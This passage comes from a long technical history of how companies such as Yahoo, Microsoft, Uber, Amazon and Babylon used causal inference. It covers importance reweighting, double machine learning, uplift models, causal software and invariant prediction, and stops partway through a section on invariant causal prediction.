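Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replay with live traffic. On about 40 million random visits from ten days in November 2009, the offline click rates of individual articles, and of the whole policy each day, came close to the live ones. The comparison was harder for three algorithms that kept learning as they ran, because Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the live page for business reasons. The team divided each algorithm's offline click rate by its live rate for each day, then plotted one algorithm's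 daily ratios against another's. A slope of 1 would mean that the business rules distorted both equally. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms and 1.113 when one was a more complicated personalized model. Replay could therefore rank algorithms even where it could not predict their exact click rates.

Li and colleagues described their problem as a special case of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning, and they used no causal graph.

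### Bing's auction as a structural causal model

Microsoft's Bing had a more complicated system. Advertisers bid for clicks, and Bing scored each ad by multiplying its bid by its estimated chance of being clicked. An ad could appear in the "mainline", the prominent position above the search results, only if its score exceeded a minimum called the reserve. A lower reserve shows users more ads, which may raise short-term revenue but eventually annoy users.

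Bottou and colleagues introduced the problem with the kidney-stone table and then showed a similar reversal in Bing's own data. They compared 2,000 pages where the top ad had a low estimated click probability with 2,000 where it had a high one. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, which suggested that a strong top ad helped the ad below it. When the team split the pages by the second ad's estimated click probability, the effect reversed in both halves. The second ad's click rate was 5.1% below a weak top ad and 4.8% below a strong one in the low half, and 18.1% and 15.6% in the high half. They thought the likely explanation was that people who are shopping click more on every ad. They did not trust the split figures either, since other confounders could have reversed the result again.

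They responded by writing down the whole auction as an SCM, with u for the user's intent, v for the stock of ads and an independent noise term in each equation:

- x = f₁(u, ε₁), the search query
- a = f₂(x, v, ε₂), the eligible ads
- b = f₃(x, v, ε₃), the bids
- q = f₄(x, a, ε₄), the scores, including the reserves
- s = f₅(a, q, b, ε₅), the slate, meaning which ads appear and where
- c = f₆(a, q, b, ε₆), the prices per click
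- y = f₇(s, u, ε₇), the clicks
- z = f₈(y, c, ε₈), the revenue

Microsoft knew f₂ to f₆ and f₈ because it had designed them. It did not know f₁ and f₇, which depend on user behaviour.

The team then asked how Bing would have performed if it had multiplied all the mainline reserves by some factor, assuming users and advertisers did not react to the change. Changing the reserves alters only the fourth equation in the model. Every other factor in the joint probability stays the same and cancels, so the team did not have to model the user. The weight for each page is P*(q | x, a) / P(q | x, a), where P* is the probability under the new reserves.

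Over five weeks, Bing collected suitable data by multiplying the reserves on each of 22 million result pages by a random number. These numbers averaged 1, and 95% of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The weights can be calculated from the distribution of the numbers. In an estimate for reserves 18% lower, a page that drew 0.8 counts as 1.19 pages, and one that drew 1.3 counts as 0.41.

Bing also actually lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate group of pages. The ads, clicks and revenue per page measured there closely matched the estimates. Comparison with a third group, which had no randomization, showed that the random multipliers slightly increased the number of mainline ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

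The team could use the same log to answer many other questions, including what would happen if the reserves varied with the query. They also found a way to tell when they couldn't answer a question from the log. They discarded pages with extreme weights and calculated how much those pages could have changed the result. If the possible change was large, they needed to randomize the reserves over a different range, whereas they could reduce ordinary sampling error just by collecting more pages.

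### Reweighting on what the user saw

The graph also showed how to learn more from the same pages. Users never see an ad's score, so in the graph the scores affect clicks only through the slate. If a different multiplier would have produced the same ads in the same places, the user would have behaved the same way, so there is no reason to weight the page by the exact multiplier drawn for it.

The team therefore worked out, for each page, the range of multipliers that would have produced the same slate. The new weight is the probability of landing in that range under the new reserves, divided by the probability under the old ones:

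w = P*(s | x, a, b) / P(s | x, a, b)

If a page would have shown the same slate for any multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, its weight under reserves 18% lower is now almost exactly 1, whether the multiplier drawn was 0.8 or 1.3. The earlier method would have given those two draws weights of 1.19 and 0.41, a difference unrelated to clicks. A page with no eligible ads would be empty under any reserve, so its weight is exactly 1.

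The variables used for reweighting must block every causal path from the intervention to the measured outcome. The slate does this for clicks but not for revenue, because the scores also set the prices. For revenue, Bottou and colleagues therefore reweighted on the slate together with the prices of the ads that users clicked. When they reran the click analysis on the same 22 million pages with the new weighting, they got much narrower bounds on the error from unexplored reserves and could make accurate estimates over a wider range. Only the weighting had changed, so the comparison works as an ablation and shows that the part derived from the graph clearly helped.

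They reduced the variance further with a model that predicts clicks. The estimate is then the model's average prediction under the new policy, plus a weighted average of its errors in the log:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ* + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ζᵢ) wᵢ

where ζᵢ is the prediction for page i as Bing actually ran it and ζᵢ* the prediction under the change. Large weights do less damage here because they multiply only the errors. Statisticians already knew this as doubly robust estimation, and Bottou and colleagues acknowledged that they had rediscovered a method in use for contextual bandits and in biostatistics. They found it clearer to draw the predictor as a node in the causal graph, but said that this was a subjective preference.

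### What Bing ran in production

In their acknowledgements, Bottou and colleagues thank a Microsoft advertising team for the chance "to deploy these ideas at scale and prove their worth". One application used 12 million pages collected over four weeks to tune the reserves and an exponent that reduced the influence of estimated click probabilities on the ranking. The team set both separately for each cluster of queries to maximize the estimated value to advertisers while limiting the average number of mainline ads.

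Bottou and colleagues thought it unwise to test new settings of the exponent with the obvious alternative, which was to rerun old auctions and predict the clicks with a model, because the exponent was meant to compensate for errors in the click model.

Bing nevertheless came to rely heavily on simulation. In *Genie*, Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe a system that reran logged auctions through Bing's own advertising code and predicted clicks with a trained model. It ran more than 10,000 optimization jobs a year and had been one of the main tools for tuning Bing's ads for three years. They criticized importance sampling, the general name for this kind of reweighting, because Bing's engineers changed the system so often that a randomized log soon came from an outdated version of the auction. The simulator could rerun old queries through the new code.

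Bayir and colleagues compared the methods over five tuning periods in April and May 2018, using A/B tests to measure what actually happened. The figures are average errors, in percentage points, when each method predicted the effect of a change in the following period:

| | Importance sampling | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per thousand searches | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Mainline ads shown | 0.41 | 0.32 |
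| Clicks | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Cost per click | 1.14 | 0.93 |

Genie's advantage is small for clicks and larger for prices and the number of ads, which depend more on Bing's code. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, on some of Bing's noisiest traffic, so it does not show that simulation is better in general. Still, the results made simulation a serious competitor to reweighting inside Microsoft, which had published the best-known causal account of reweighting.

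Genie's developers also drew a causal graph. They divided it into a system layer that they could rerun and an input layer, including users' clicks, that they had to model. Bottou and colleagues had already explained the trade-off between rerunning a system and reweighting its logged data in similar terms. Rerunning requires knowing every function between the change and the outcome, while reweighting requires randomization but only needs the probabilities that the change affects.

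### Recommendations and search rankings

In the Yahoo and Bing experiments, the company controlled the randomness. Film ratings are harder to learn from because people mostly choose what to watch and tend to rate films they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, and weighted each rating by one over the probability of observing it.

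They first tested the idea on a partly artificial set of film ratings. They knew every rating but revealed only about 5%, mostly high ones. One set of predictions wrongly changed some one-star ratings to five stars and had a true average error of 0.102. Another changed some four-star ratings to five stars and had a true average error of 0.026. The ordinary average over the revealed ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173 respectively, which made the worse predictions look better. On average, the IPS estimates matched both true errors to three decimal places.

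Schnabel and colleagues then tried a standard recommendation model with and without weights on two real datasets. In both, they trained the model on ratings of items people had chosen themselves and tested it on ratings of randomly chosen items.

| | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs (15,400 users) | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats in a simulated shop (290 users) | 1.202 | 1.093 |

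The errors are mean squared errors on a five-point scale. The reduction is 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. For songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using a small sample of random ratings, which a company would have to collect specially. For coats, they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats, so the 9% figure is probably a better guide to what a company could expect without such a sample.

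Search engines have a related problem called position bias. People click on the top results partly because they are at the top, so a ranking model trained on raw clicks learns to repeat the existing order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues, modified SVM-Rank, a standard method for ranking clicked results as high as possible. The new version, Propensity SVM-Rank, weights each click by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the user looked at that position. If everyone looks at the first result and one user in five looks at the fifth, a click on the fifth counts five times as much. When all the propensities are equal, the method is the same as ordinary SVM-Rank.

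With correct propensities and enough clicks, the weighted method learns the same ranking as a model trained on true relevance labels, as *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains. The propensities are the method's weak point because the search engine records where it put a result but not whether anyone looked at it. It has to estimate the propensities, for example by occasionally swapping results. A result that never appears on the page has a propensity of zero, so weighting cannot correct for its missing clicks.

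### What the graph added

None of these methods depended on Pearl's theory. The weighting goes back to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling, and physicists and statisticians were using importance sampling in simulations at about the same time. Schnabel and colleagues took the estimator in *Recommendations as Treatments* from textbooks on sampling, missing data and potential outcomes, and their reference list does not include Pearl. Causal inference in the broad sense did shape the paper, including its title, but the influence came from the tradition of Neyman and Rubin. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (Yao, Chu and colleagues, 2020) also presents reweighting within the potential-outcomes framework and lists advertising and recommendation among its applications.

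In the Bing case, by contrast, a structural causal model demonstrably changed the calculation. Bottou and colleagues say that they largely follow Pearl's framework, and one of them, Jonas Peters, specialized in causal inference. They considered the do-calculus but chose "much simpler causal inference techniques" instead. The do-calculus shows which probabilities to combine, but they objected that combining them can amplify the errors in estimating them, and an advertising company needs an answer with a reliable margin of error. In any case, randomization had already solved the identification problem that the do-calculus is meant for.

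The SCM mainly organized the problem. It separated what Microsoft knew from what it didn't and showed which factors would cancel, which is influence at the grade of concept. The slate method goes further and barely reaches the grade of machinery. The team derived the new weights by altering one factor of the graph's joint probability and summing out the scores, and chose the reweighting variables with an explicit rule about paths in the graph.

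A statistician could have found the same weights without a graph, by averaging the original weights over all the multipliers that lead to the same slate. Conditional Monte Carlo, a technique from the 1950s, uses this kind of averaging. But the Bing team found the weights through the graph, so it is fair to credit the SCM with improving an estimator that Microsoft could have had anyway.

The most ambitious part of the paper had less effect. Bottou and colleagues wanted to drop the assumption that advertisers don't react, and they worked out a way to estimate how bids would shift after a small change in the scoring. They wrote that this programme had "not yet been fully realized".

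### Use in 2025 and 2026

Companies still use these methods. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix chooses the artwork and other material that promotes its titles. Netflix randomizes its choices on part of its traffic, logs the exact probability of each choice, and uses IPS to compare new models with the current one before any A/B test. The calculation is the same as in the two-ad example and requires no causal graph. Hayashi, Goda and Saito report in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) that most current estimators rely on IPS, a model that predicts the outcome, or a doubly robust combination of the two.

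The main obstacle is that many systems don't record usable probabilities. Some rankers always return the same list for the same request, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that this severely biases estimators that depend on random choices. Large advertising systems choose ads in several stages, so the overall probability of showing a particular ad is often unavailable. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) address this at Meta by training a model to predict outcomes, with extra weight on the kinds of cases that the candidate policies would produce more often. On production traffic, they identified the best policy most often when they added a doubly robust correction to the model. Coauthor Murat Ali Bayir led the work on Genie at Bing.

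## 2016 to 2026: treatment-effect estimation and the causal software companies run

Reweighting clicks worked because a program had randomized its choices and logged their probabilities. Companies have no such log for many business questions. If a shop gives its biggest customers the largest discounts, raw sales can't show whether discounts raise spending, because big customers would have spent more anyway. The shop can adjust for what it knows about its customers, as the hospital's analyst adjusted for stone size. But it may know hundreds of things about each customer, and few customers will share any given combination. From about 2016, economists and statisticians began to use machine learning to make these adjustments.

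### Double machine learning

The best-known method comes from Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, which appeared in a journal in 2018. Their main example is the partially linear model:

- Y = θD + g(X) + U
- D = m(X) + V

For the shop, Y is a customer's spending, D is the discount and X is everything the shop knows about the customer. The shop wants to estimate θ, the extra spending that each extra pound of discount causes. The function g describes how customers' characteristics affect their spending, and m describes how the shop sets discounts. Both functions can be as complicated as we like. U and V are noise terms. V averages zero among customers with the same characteristics, and U averages zero among customers with the same characteristics and the same discount.

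An obvious approach is to train a model to estimate g, subtract its estimate ĝ from spending, and regress what remains on the discount:

θ̂ = Σ D(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ D²

This gives a biased answer because machine-learning methods avoid fitting noise by pulling their predictions towards something simpler, which makes ĝ systematically wrong for some customers. If ĝ is too low for the customers who get large discounts, the spending it fails to predict is counted as an effect of the discounts.

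An invented example shows the size of the problem. Half the customers are large and half are small. Large customers get £1 more than the average discount and small ones £1 less, and chance moves each discount up or down by another £1. D is the discount minus the average discount. An extra £1 of discount raises spending by £2, but ĝ is £2 too low for large customers and £2 too high for small ones. Even with plenty of data, the regression gives θ̂ = £3 instead of £2.

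Double machine learning adds a second prediction problem:

1. Split the customers at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one model to estimate g and another to predict the discount from X. Call the second model m̂.
3. On the second half, compute V̂ = D − m̂(X), the part of each discount that the customer's characteristics do not predict.
4. Estimate the effect as θ̌ = Σ V̂(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ V̂D.
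5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

If m̂ is also imperfect and puts the two groups' discounts 90p from the average instead of £1, the estimate is £2.18, even though ĝ is as bad as before. With a perfect m̂, the estimate would be exactly £2.

In the first regression, the bias is proportional to the average of m(X) × (g(X) − ĝ(X)), so it shrinks only as fast as the error in ĝ. In the second, the bias is roughly proportional to the average of (m̂(X) − m(X)) × (ĝ(X) − g(X)), the product of two errors, so it can shrink faster. With 10,000 customers, ordinary sampling error is on the order of 1/100. A model error on the order of 1/10 would be far too large in the first regression, but the product of two such errors in the second is also about 1/100. As the data grow, the bias becomes negligible relative to sampling error if both models' errors shrink slightly faster than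 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of customers.

The same property can be stated as a condition on the equation that the estimator solves, called its score:

average of (Y − θD − g(X)) × (D − m(X)) = 0

If we change g by a small amount h(X), the average changes by −E[h(X)V], which is zero because V averages zero at every X. If we change m instead, the average changes by −E[U h(X)], which is zero because U also averages zero at every X. Small mistakes in either function therefore have no first-order effect on θ. This property is called Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced potential outcomes. The first regression's score has D in place of D − m(X), so a small change in g shifts its average by −E[h(X)D], which is usually not zero. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this non-orthogonal score uses all the variation in the treatment but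 adjusts only for the controls' effect on the outcome.

Splitting the data, called cross-fitting when the halves swap roles, deals with another part of the error, the average of V × (ĝ(X) − g(X)). If ĝ learned from other customers, its error for this customer is unrelated to V, the chance part of this customer's discount, and the average tends to zero. If it learned from the same customers, it may have partly memorized their spending, including any spending that the chance part of the discount caused. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example in which ĝ equals g(X) plus a tiny fraction of each customer's own deviation from g(X). This ĝ is almost as accurate as an estimate can be, yet without splitting, the bias in θ becomes much larger than the sampling error as the sample grows.

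The method does not determine which columns the shop should put in X. If X leaves out a confounder, or includes something that the discount affects, double machine learning gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A causal graph could help the shop choose the columns, but the estimator comes from econometrics and semiparametric statistics. Econometricians were already using the partially linear model in the 1980s, and James Robins, who introduced the G-computation formula, coauthored the double machine learning paper.

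### Causal forests and uplift models

The shop might also want to know which customers respond most to a discount. In potential outcomes, this is the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Stefan Wager and Susan Athey's causal forest estimates how a treatment's effect varies between people by adapting the random forest, which averages many decision trees. An ordinary tree might split customers into groups that spend different amounts, whereas a causal tree splits them into groups in which the treatment has different effects. Suppose an offer raises spending from £10 to £11 among the young and from £20 to £21 among the old. An ordinary tree would split on age, but a causal tree would not, because the effect is £1 in both groups. It would split on newsletter subscription if the offer did nothing for subscribers and raised other customers' spending by £2. The "honest"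 version uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance differences that influenced the splits are not reported as effects.

Marketing analysts had reached the same problem independently. In 1999, Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry wrote about modelling the change in behaviour that a mailing causes, now called uplift. The simplest uplift method trains one model on customers who got the offer and another on those who didn't, then subtracts their predictions. Another method recodes the outcome. If a random half of customers got the offer, each purchase after an offer counts as +2 and each purchase without one as −2. Suppose 6 of 50 customers buy something after getting the offer, and 4 of 50 similar customers buy something without it. The average is (12 − 8)/100, or 4 percentage points, which is the difference between the purchase rates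 of 12% and 8%. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, and it allows any ordinary prediction model to be trained to predict uplift. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) brings the two literatures together and lists software for both.

Work on treatment-effect estimation usually defines effects in terms of potential outcomes. *Causal Machine Learning in Information Systems Research* (von Zahn, Güler and colleagues, 2026) calls potential outcomes the most widely used foundation for modern causal machine learning and cites double machine learning and causal forests as examples. *A Survey of Deep Causal Models and Their Industrial Applications* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines effects the same way for neural networks.

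Uber's use of uplift models shows that a company may have little need for a causal graph. *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (2019) describes a shared tool for teams across Uber. A team supplies a group of users, their features, the outcome it wants and the tag of a randomized experiment, and the tool returns a predicted uplift for each user. It can also compare several offers after subtracting their costs. Randomization has already removed the confounding, so the team doesn't have to work out whether the effect can be identified. Uber's researchers then published CausalML, a software package whose first version contained eight uplift algorithms, according to *CausalML* (2020). Causal inference in the broad sense clearly shaped these tools, but structural causal models appear to have contributed little.

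### Good decisions from wrong estimates

Most companies did less than Uber. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) observed that data-savvy firms routinely ran A/B tests to evaluate their targeting, but very few built causal models to do the targeting. Advertisers usually showed ads to the people most likely to buy, including many who would have bought anyway. Fernández-Loría and Provost argued that this can be sensible.

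They imagine a firm that should send an offer to anyone whose chance of buying it would raise by at least one percentage point. The firm has to get each customer on the right side of that line, and any further accuracy is wasted. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 customers. One model learned from plentiful but confounded sales records, and the other from a small experiment. The effects, in percentage points, are invented:

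| | True effect | Confounded model | Experimental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Occasional customers | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Lapsed customers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The confounded model greatly overestimates the effects because the firm used to send its offers to people who were about to buy. It still picks the right two groups and gains 44 purchases. The experimental model is much more accurate, but a small chance error in its estimate for occasional customers causes it to leave them out, so it gains only 30.

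Bias of a different size or direction could just as easily have ruined the first model, so the example isn't a reason to use confounded data in general. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect such data to help when the bias is largest for the people with the largest effects, or when cheap data reduce random error by more than they add bias.

They tested a related idea on about 14 million users from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads to a random 85% of them. A causal tree predicted the ad's effect on each user, while an ordinary decision tree, trained only on users who saw no ad, predicted who would buy without one. Targeting ads by the ordinary tree's predictions gained at least as many purchases as targeting by the causal tree's, at every level of spending. Purchases are easier to predict than an ad's small effect on them, and here the people likely to buy were also the people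 whom ads influenced. A company trying to stop customers from leaving couldn't rely on this, because the customers most likely to leave may be the ones whom no incentive would keep.

*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) describes what a wrong estimate must still get right to be useful for a decision. If a firm can afford only 1,000 offers, its scores need only rank customers correctly by effect. If it wants to make an offer to everyone whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold, such as one point, it must also know which score corresponds to that effect. The confounded scores in the table rank the groups correctly, but a cut-off of 1 works only because no group with a small effect happens to score above it.

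This argument limits the commercial value of any theory of causal effects, Rubin's as much as Pearl's. Experiments are still useful, though, since Fernández-Loría and Provost needed Criteo's randomized ads to tell that the ordinary tree did well.

### Why economists did without graphs

In economics, where accurate effect estimates do matter, researchers had another reason to ignore Pearl. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019, revised 2020), Imbens asked why economists had made so little use of graphs.

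Imbens's main explanation is that economists reuse a few research designs, such as instrumental variables or comparing people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off. These designs involve few variables, and somebody has already worked out what each one identifies, so an economist who uses one doesn't need the do-calculus to derive it. The hard parts are defending the design in a particular case and estimating the effect from limited data, and Imbens finds that books on causal graphs offer little help with either. He also complains that these books rely on toy examples, which make the graphs look like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

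He compares graphs with other methods that economists took from outside their field. The cut-off design came from psychology and machine learning from computer science, and both spread quickly once researchers saw detailed examples of what they could do. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the essay, because it is hard to blame the neglect of graphs on a dislike of outside ideas when economists adopted these two so readily.

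Pearl rejects the suggestion that economics is special. In a 2014 passage that Imbens quotes, Pearl wrote that he had compared typical problems in economics with those in epidemiology, where graphs were more popular, and found them "strikingly similar". He also thinks economists misjudge their own assumptions. In *The Book of Why*, he and Mackenzie write that he has never found anyone who can explain ignorability in terms its users could assess. Imbens replies that ignorability underlies a vast body of applied work and that researchers can move easily between its algebraic and graphical forms.

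Imbens and Pearl also disagree about what counts as a cause. Imbens doubts that do(obesity = x) means anything useful if exercise, diet and surgery would change mortality by different amounts. Pearl accepts that those effects may differ but says the operator describes a "virtual intervention" that sets obesity directly and leaves everything else alone. Imbens's position is stronger for a government choosing a health policy, since no policy can set obesity directly. Pearl's definition would be more useful to someone trying to understand how a disease develops.

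Pearl's arguments show why economists might benefit from graphs, but they don't contradict the fact that few had adopted them. Imbens concedes that graphs simplify some causal questions in complex models with many variables, and large technology companies have many systems of that kind.

### Software that starts from a graph

Microsoft researchers released DoWhy, a free Python library, in 2018. Sharma and Kiciman (2020), in *DoWhy*, divide an analysis into four steps:

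1. **Model.** The analyst draws a causal graph.
2. **Identify.** The software searches the graph for valid ways to compute the effect, including back-door adjustment, the front-door formula and instrumental variables.
3. **Estimate.** A statistical method calculates the effect.
4. **Refute.** The software tests how the estimate behaves when it changes the data or the assumptions.

The second step uses Pearl's theory, and by 2022 it included an algorithm for the general identification problem. The third mostly uses methods from the potential-outcomes tradition.

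One of DoWhy's refutation tests replaces the treatment with random labels, which should reduce the estimated effect to about zero. This can catch a faulty calculation but not a missing confounder. An analysis of the kidney-stone data that left out stone size would pass, because random labels would show no difference between the operations even though the real comparison was confounded. DoWhy can also simulate a hidden confounder and report how much the estimate changes, but the analyst still has to judge how strong a real one might be.

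Most causal packages begin at the third step:

| Package | What the analyst supplies | Does it work out what to adjust for? |
|---|---|---|
| DoWhy | Data and a causal graph | Yes |
| Ananke | Data and a causal graph | Yes |
| EconML | Data and a chosen set of controls or instruments | No |
| CausalML | Data, often from an experiment, and chosen features | No |
| grf (causal forests) | Data and chosen features | No |

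*DoWhy* (2021) notes that Ananke also covers identification but offers fewer ways to estimate an effect. EconML, another Microsoft library, provides double machine learning and causal forests, and DoWhy can pass its results to EconML for estimation.

*A Causal AI Suite for Decision-Making* (Kıcıman, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates DoWhy and EconML together on data for 10,000 simulated business customers. Another program inferred a causal graph from the data, with some constraints supplied by the team. To estimate the effect of technical support on revenue, DoWhy used the graph to select variables for back-door adjustment. It selected every candidate except one, and EconML then ran double machine learning. This is influence at the grade of machinery, though the graph analysis only removed one variable from the list an analyst might have adjusted for without it.

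Users may get less from the identification step in practice. DoWhy accepts a partial graph and treats the remaining variables as potential confounders, so someone can run it without thinking carefully about which variables cause which. Kıcıman and colleagues found that data scientists and subject experts often struggled to turn their knowledge into a correct graph. They counted over 1.5 million downloads of DoWhy and EconML, but downloads don't measure how many users drew a graph.

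### Root causes at Amazon

In 2022 Microsoft moved DoWhy to PyWhy, an independent organization it set up with Amazon, and Amazon added a module called DoWhy-GCM. Most causal packages estimate what an action would do, but this module is mainly for finding out why something happened. In *DoWhy-GCM*, Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues (2022) explain that the user supplies a graph of the whole system and the software fits an equation with a noise term to every variable, which produces a structural causal model estimated from data. Amazon Science's *AWS contributes novel causal machine learning algorithms to DoWhy Python library* reports that Amazon teams from supply chain to cloud computing had already used the algorithms, which would mean that formal causal methods were used in production. But the announcement does not describe any decision that the algorithms changed.

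*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about a system that Amazon runs to explain changes in sales. If a seller's price falls from £10 to £8 and its sales rise from 100 units to 130, its revenue rises from £1,000 to £1,040. The usual business method, a metric tree, splits the £40 increase by arithmetic into a £240 gain from the 30 extra units at the new price and a £200 loss from the price cut on the original 100 units.

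This ignores the fact that lower prices sell more units. If last year's data show that each £1 cut adds 10 sales, the price cut alone would have raised sales to 120. Only the last 10 units, worth £80, need another explanation, and the price cut really cost £40. The full graphical method also uses the arrow from price to units, but it averages over both orders in which the two changes could have happened:

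| | Due to price | Due to other changes in units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Metric tree | −£200 | +£240 |
| Full graphical method | −£50 | +£90 |
| Metric tree with one causal arrow | −£40 | +£80 |

The result in this invented example depends almost entirely on one arrow. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in simulations. When only the price changed, the plain tree wrongly attributed the effect to the number of units, while both causal methods were close to correct. When the price and the number of units both changed, the tree with an arrow was the most accurate.

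Amazon deployed that method. The system covers more than 130 metrics. In the published example, the team added only two arrows, from price to units sold and from page views to the share of visitors who buy. The analysis took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the full method. Zhou and colleagues also found the full method unreliable with only a month of daily data and hard to trust when nobody could be sure the whole graph was correct. Their criticism is more credible because two of them, Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum, helped develop the full method.

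Formal causal inference influenced the deployed system at the level of concept. An economist could have corrected the tree using only the idea that demand depends on price, but this team found the correction by studying a graphical method and keeping the part that worked.

Amazon's cloud division used a graph to trace network failures to their causes, since one fault can set off many alarms. Chraim, Janzing and Evans (2026), in *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks*, built the graph from 25,474 incidents. They drew an arrow from one kind of event to another if the first helped to predict the second, a test that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. They then used conditional independence tests to separate direct links from indirect ones. To diagnose a new incident, the system follows the arrows from each possible cause to the failure. It scores each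 path by multiplying the probabilities that one event follows another after the observed delay.

Engineers used it in more than 800 incidents over seven months. In a blind test on 35 incidents with known causes, its top three suggestions included the right cause in 30, and its answer matched exactly in 26. The graph was partly wrong. It contained loops, which the usual theory rules out, and it showed faulty links causing hardware errors when engineers knew that the reverse was usually true. The independence tests come from the theory of causal graphs, but the system uses their output mainly to show which alarms tend to follow which. The accuracy figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how much the causal part contributes.

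Other firms sell this kind of analysis. causaLens' *Root Cause Analysis* advertises decisionOS, a product for areas such as manufacturing and supply chains that shows the path from a root cause to a problem on a causal graph. This sales page is evidence that the firm expected causal graphs to attract customers, but not that the graphs improved anyone's decisions.

### Counterfactual diagnosis at Babylon

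The most ambitious use of Pearl's theory in a company's research came from Babylon Health, a British firm whose app assessed patients' symptoms. Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri published the work in 2020 as *Improving the Accuracy of Medical Diagnosis with Causal Machine Learning*. Diagnostic programs usually rank diseases by their probability given the symptoms. Richens and colleagues objected that a probable disease may not be the one causing the symptoms. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, but angina would better explain those symptoms.

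For each disease, their algorithm calculates the expected number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear if a doctor could cure that disease and change nothing else. This is a counterfactual, the top of Pearl's three levels, so calculating it required a full SCM. The team obtained one by assuming that each disease independently either triggers a symptom or fails to.

The researchers tested both algorithms on 1,671 written cases against 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed some of the cases. The doctors averaged 71.4% accuracy. Ranking diseases by probability scored 72.5%, and ranking them by the counterfactual scored 77.3%, which placed it in the top quarter of the doctors. Both algorithms used the same disease model, so the gain of nearly five points can be attributed to the counterfactual step. Formal causal inference therefore improved a research result, but the study reports no use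 of the algorithm with patients. Babylon's British and American businesses collapsed in 2023.

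## 2016 to 2026: do causal features make models work in new settings?

Most machine-learning systems only make predictions, and it is less obvious why causes should matter for that. A program that looks for undiagnosed diabetes can use high blood pressure as a clue, whether it causes diabetes or results from it.

From about 2016, researchers argued that a model should keep working in new settings if it predicts an outcome from its causes. Some features that predict diabetes at one hospital may mislead at another, but the causes of diabetes should act the same way at both, so a model that used only those causes should remain accurate. If they were right, SCMs would help almost anyone who trains a model, including people with no interest in the effects of actions.

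### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose an SCM contains the equation Y = f(X) + U, where Y is the target, X is the list of features, U is noise, and f uses only the features that are direct causes of Y. Someone then sets all the features by intervention to some values a. For squared error, the guarantee is

f = argmin_g sup_a E[(Y − g(X))² | do(X = a)]

No predictor g has a smaller worst-case error than f, the function that produces Y. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt give a more general version, which they credit to the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen.

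After the intervention, Y equals f(a) + U, because features that are effects of Y no longer respond to it. The error of g is therefore (f(a) − g(a))² + σ², where σ² is the variance of U. If g = f, the error is σ² for every a, and any other g does worse for some a. This proof uses the do-operator but not the do-calculus.

It also needs strong assumptions. The features must include every direct cause of the target. Ordinary training recovers f only if no unmeasured variable affects both the target and its causes. The equation for Y, including its noise, must be the same in the new setting, and any difference between the settings must come from interventions on the features.

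Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use an example with three variables:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

We can think of X₁ as exposure to a toxin, Y as lung damage and X₂ as the reading on a lung test. If σ² is 10, the best predictor is X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, which relies mostly on the test and has an average squared error of 0.91. The best predictor that uses only the cause, X₁, has an error of 10. But if a new hospital's test reads 10 units too high, the first predictor's error rises to about 84, while the second's stays at 10.

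So the guarantee comes at a price, which the hospital pays every day in exchange for protection against a change that may never happen.

### Using stability to find causes

A hospital often doesn't know which features are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument around. If a causal predictor is stable across settings, then stability is evidence about what the causes are. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), needs data from several settings, which the literature calls environments:

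1. Take every possible subset of the features.
2. Test whether each subset predicts the target in the same way in every environment.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

Apart from statistical error, the true set of direct causes should pass the test, so any feature that appears in every passing subset must be one of the causes.

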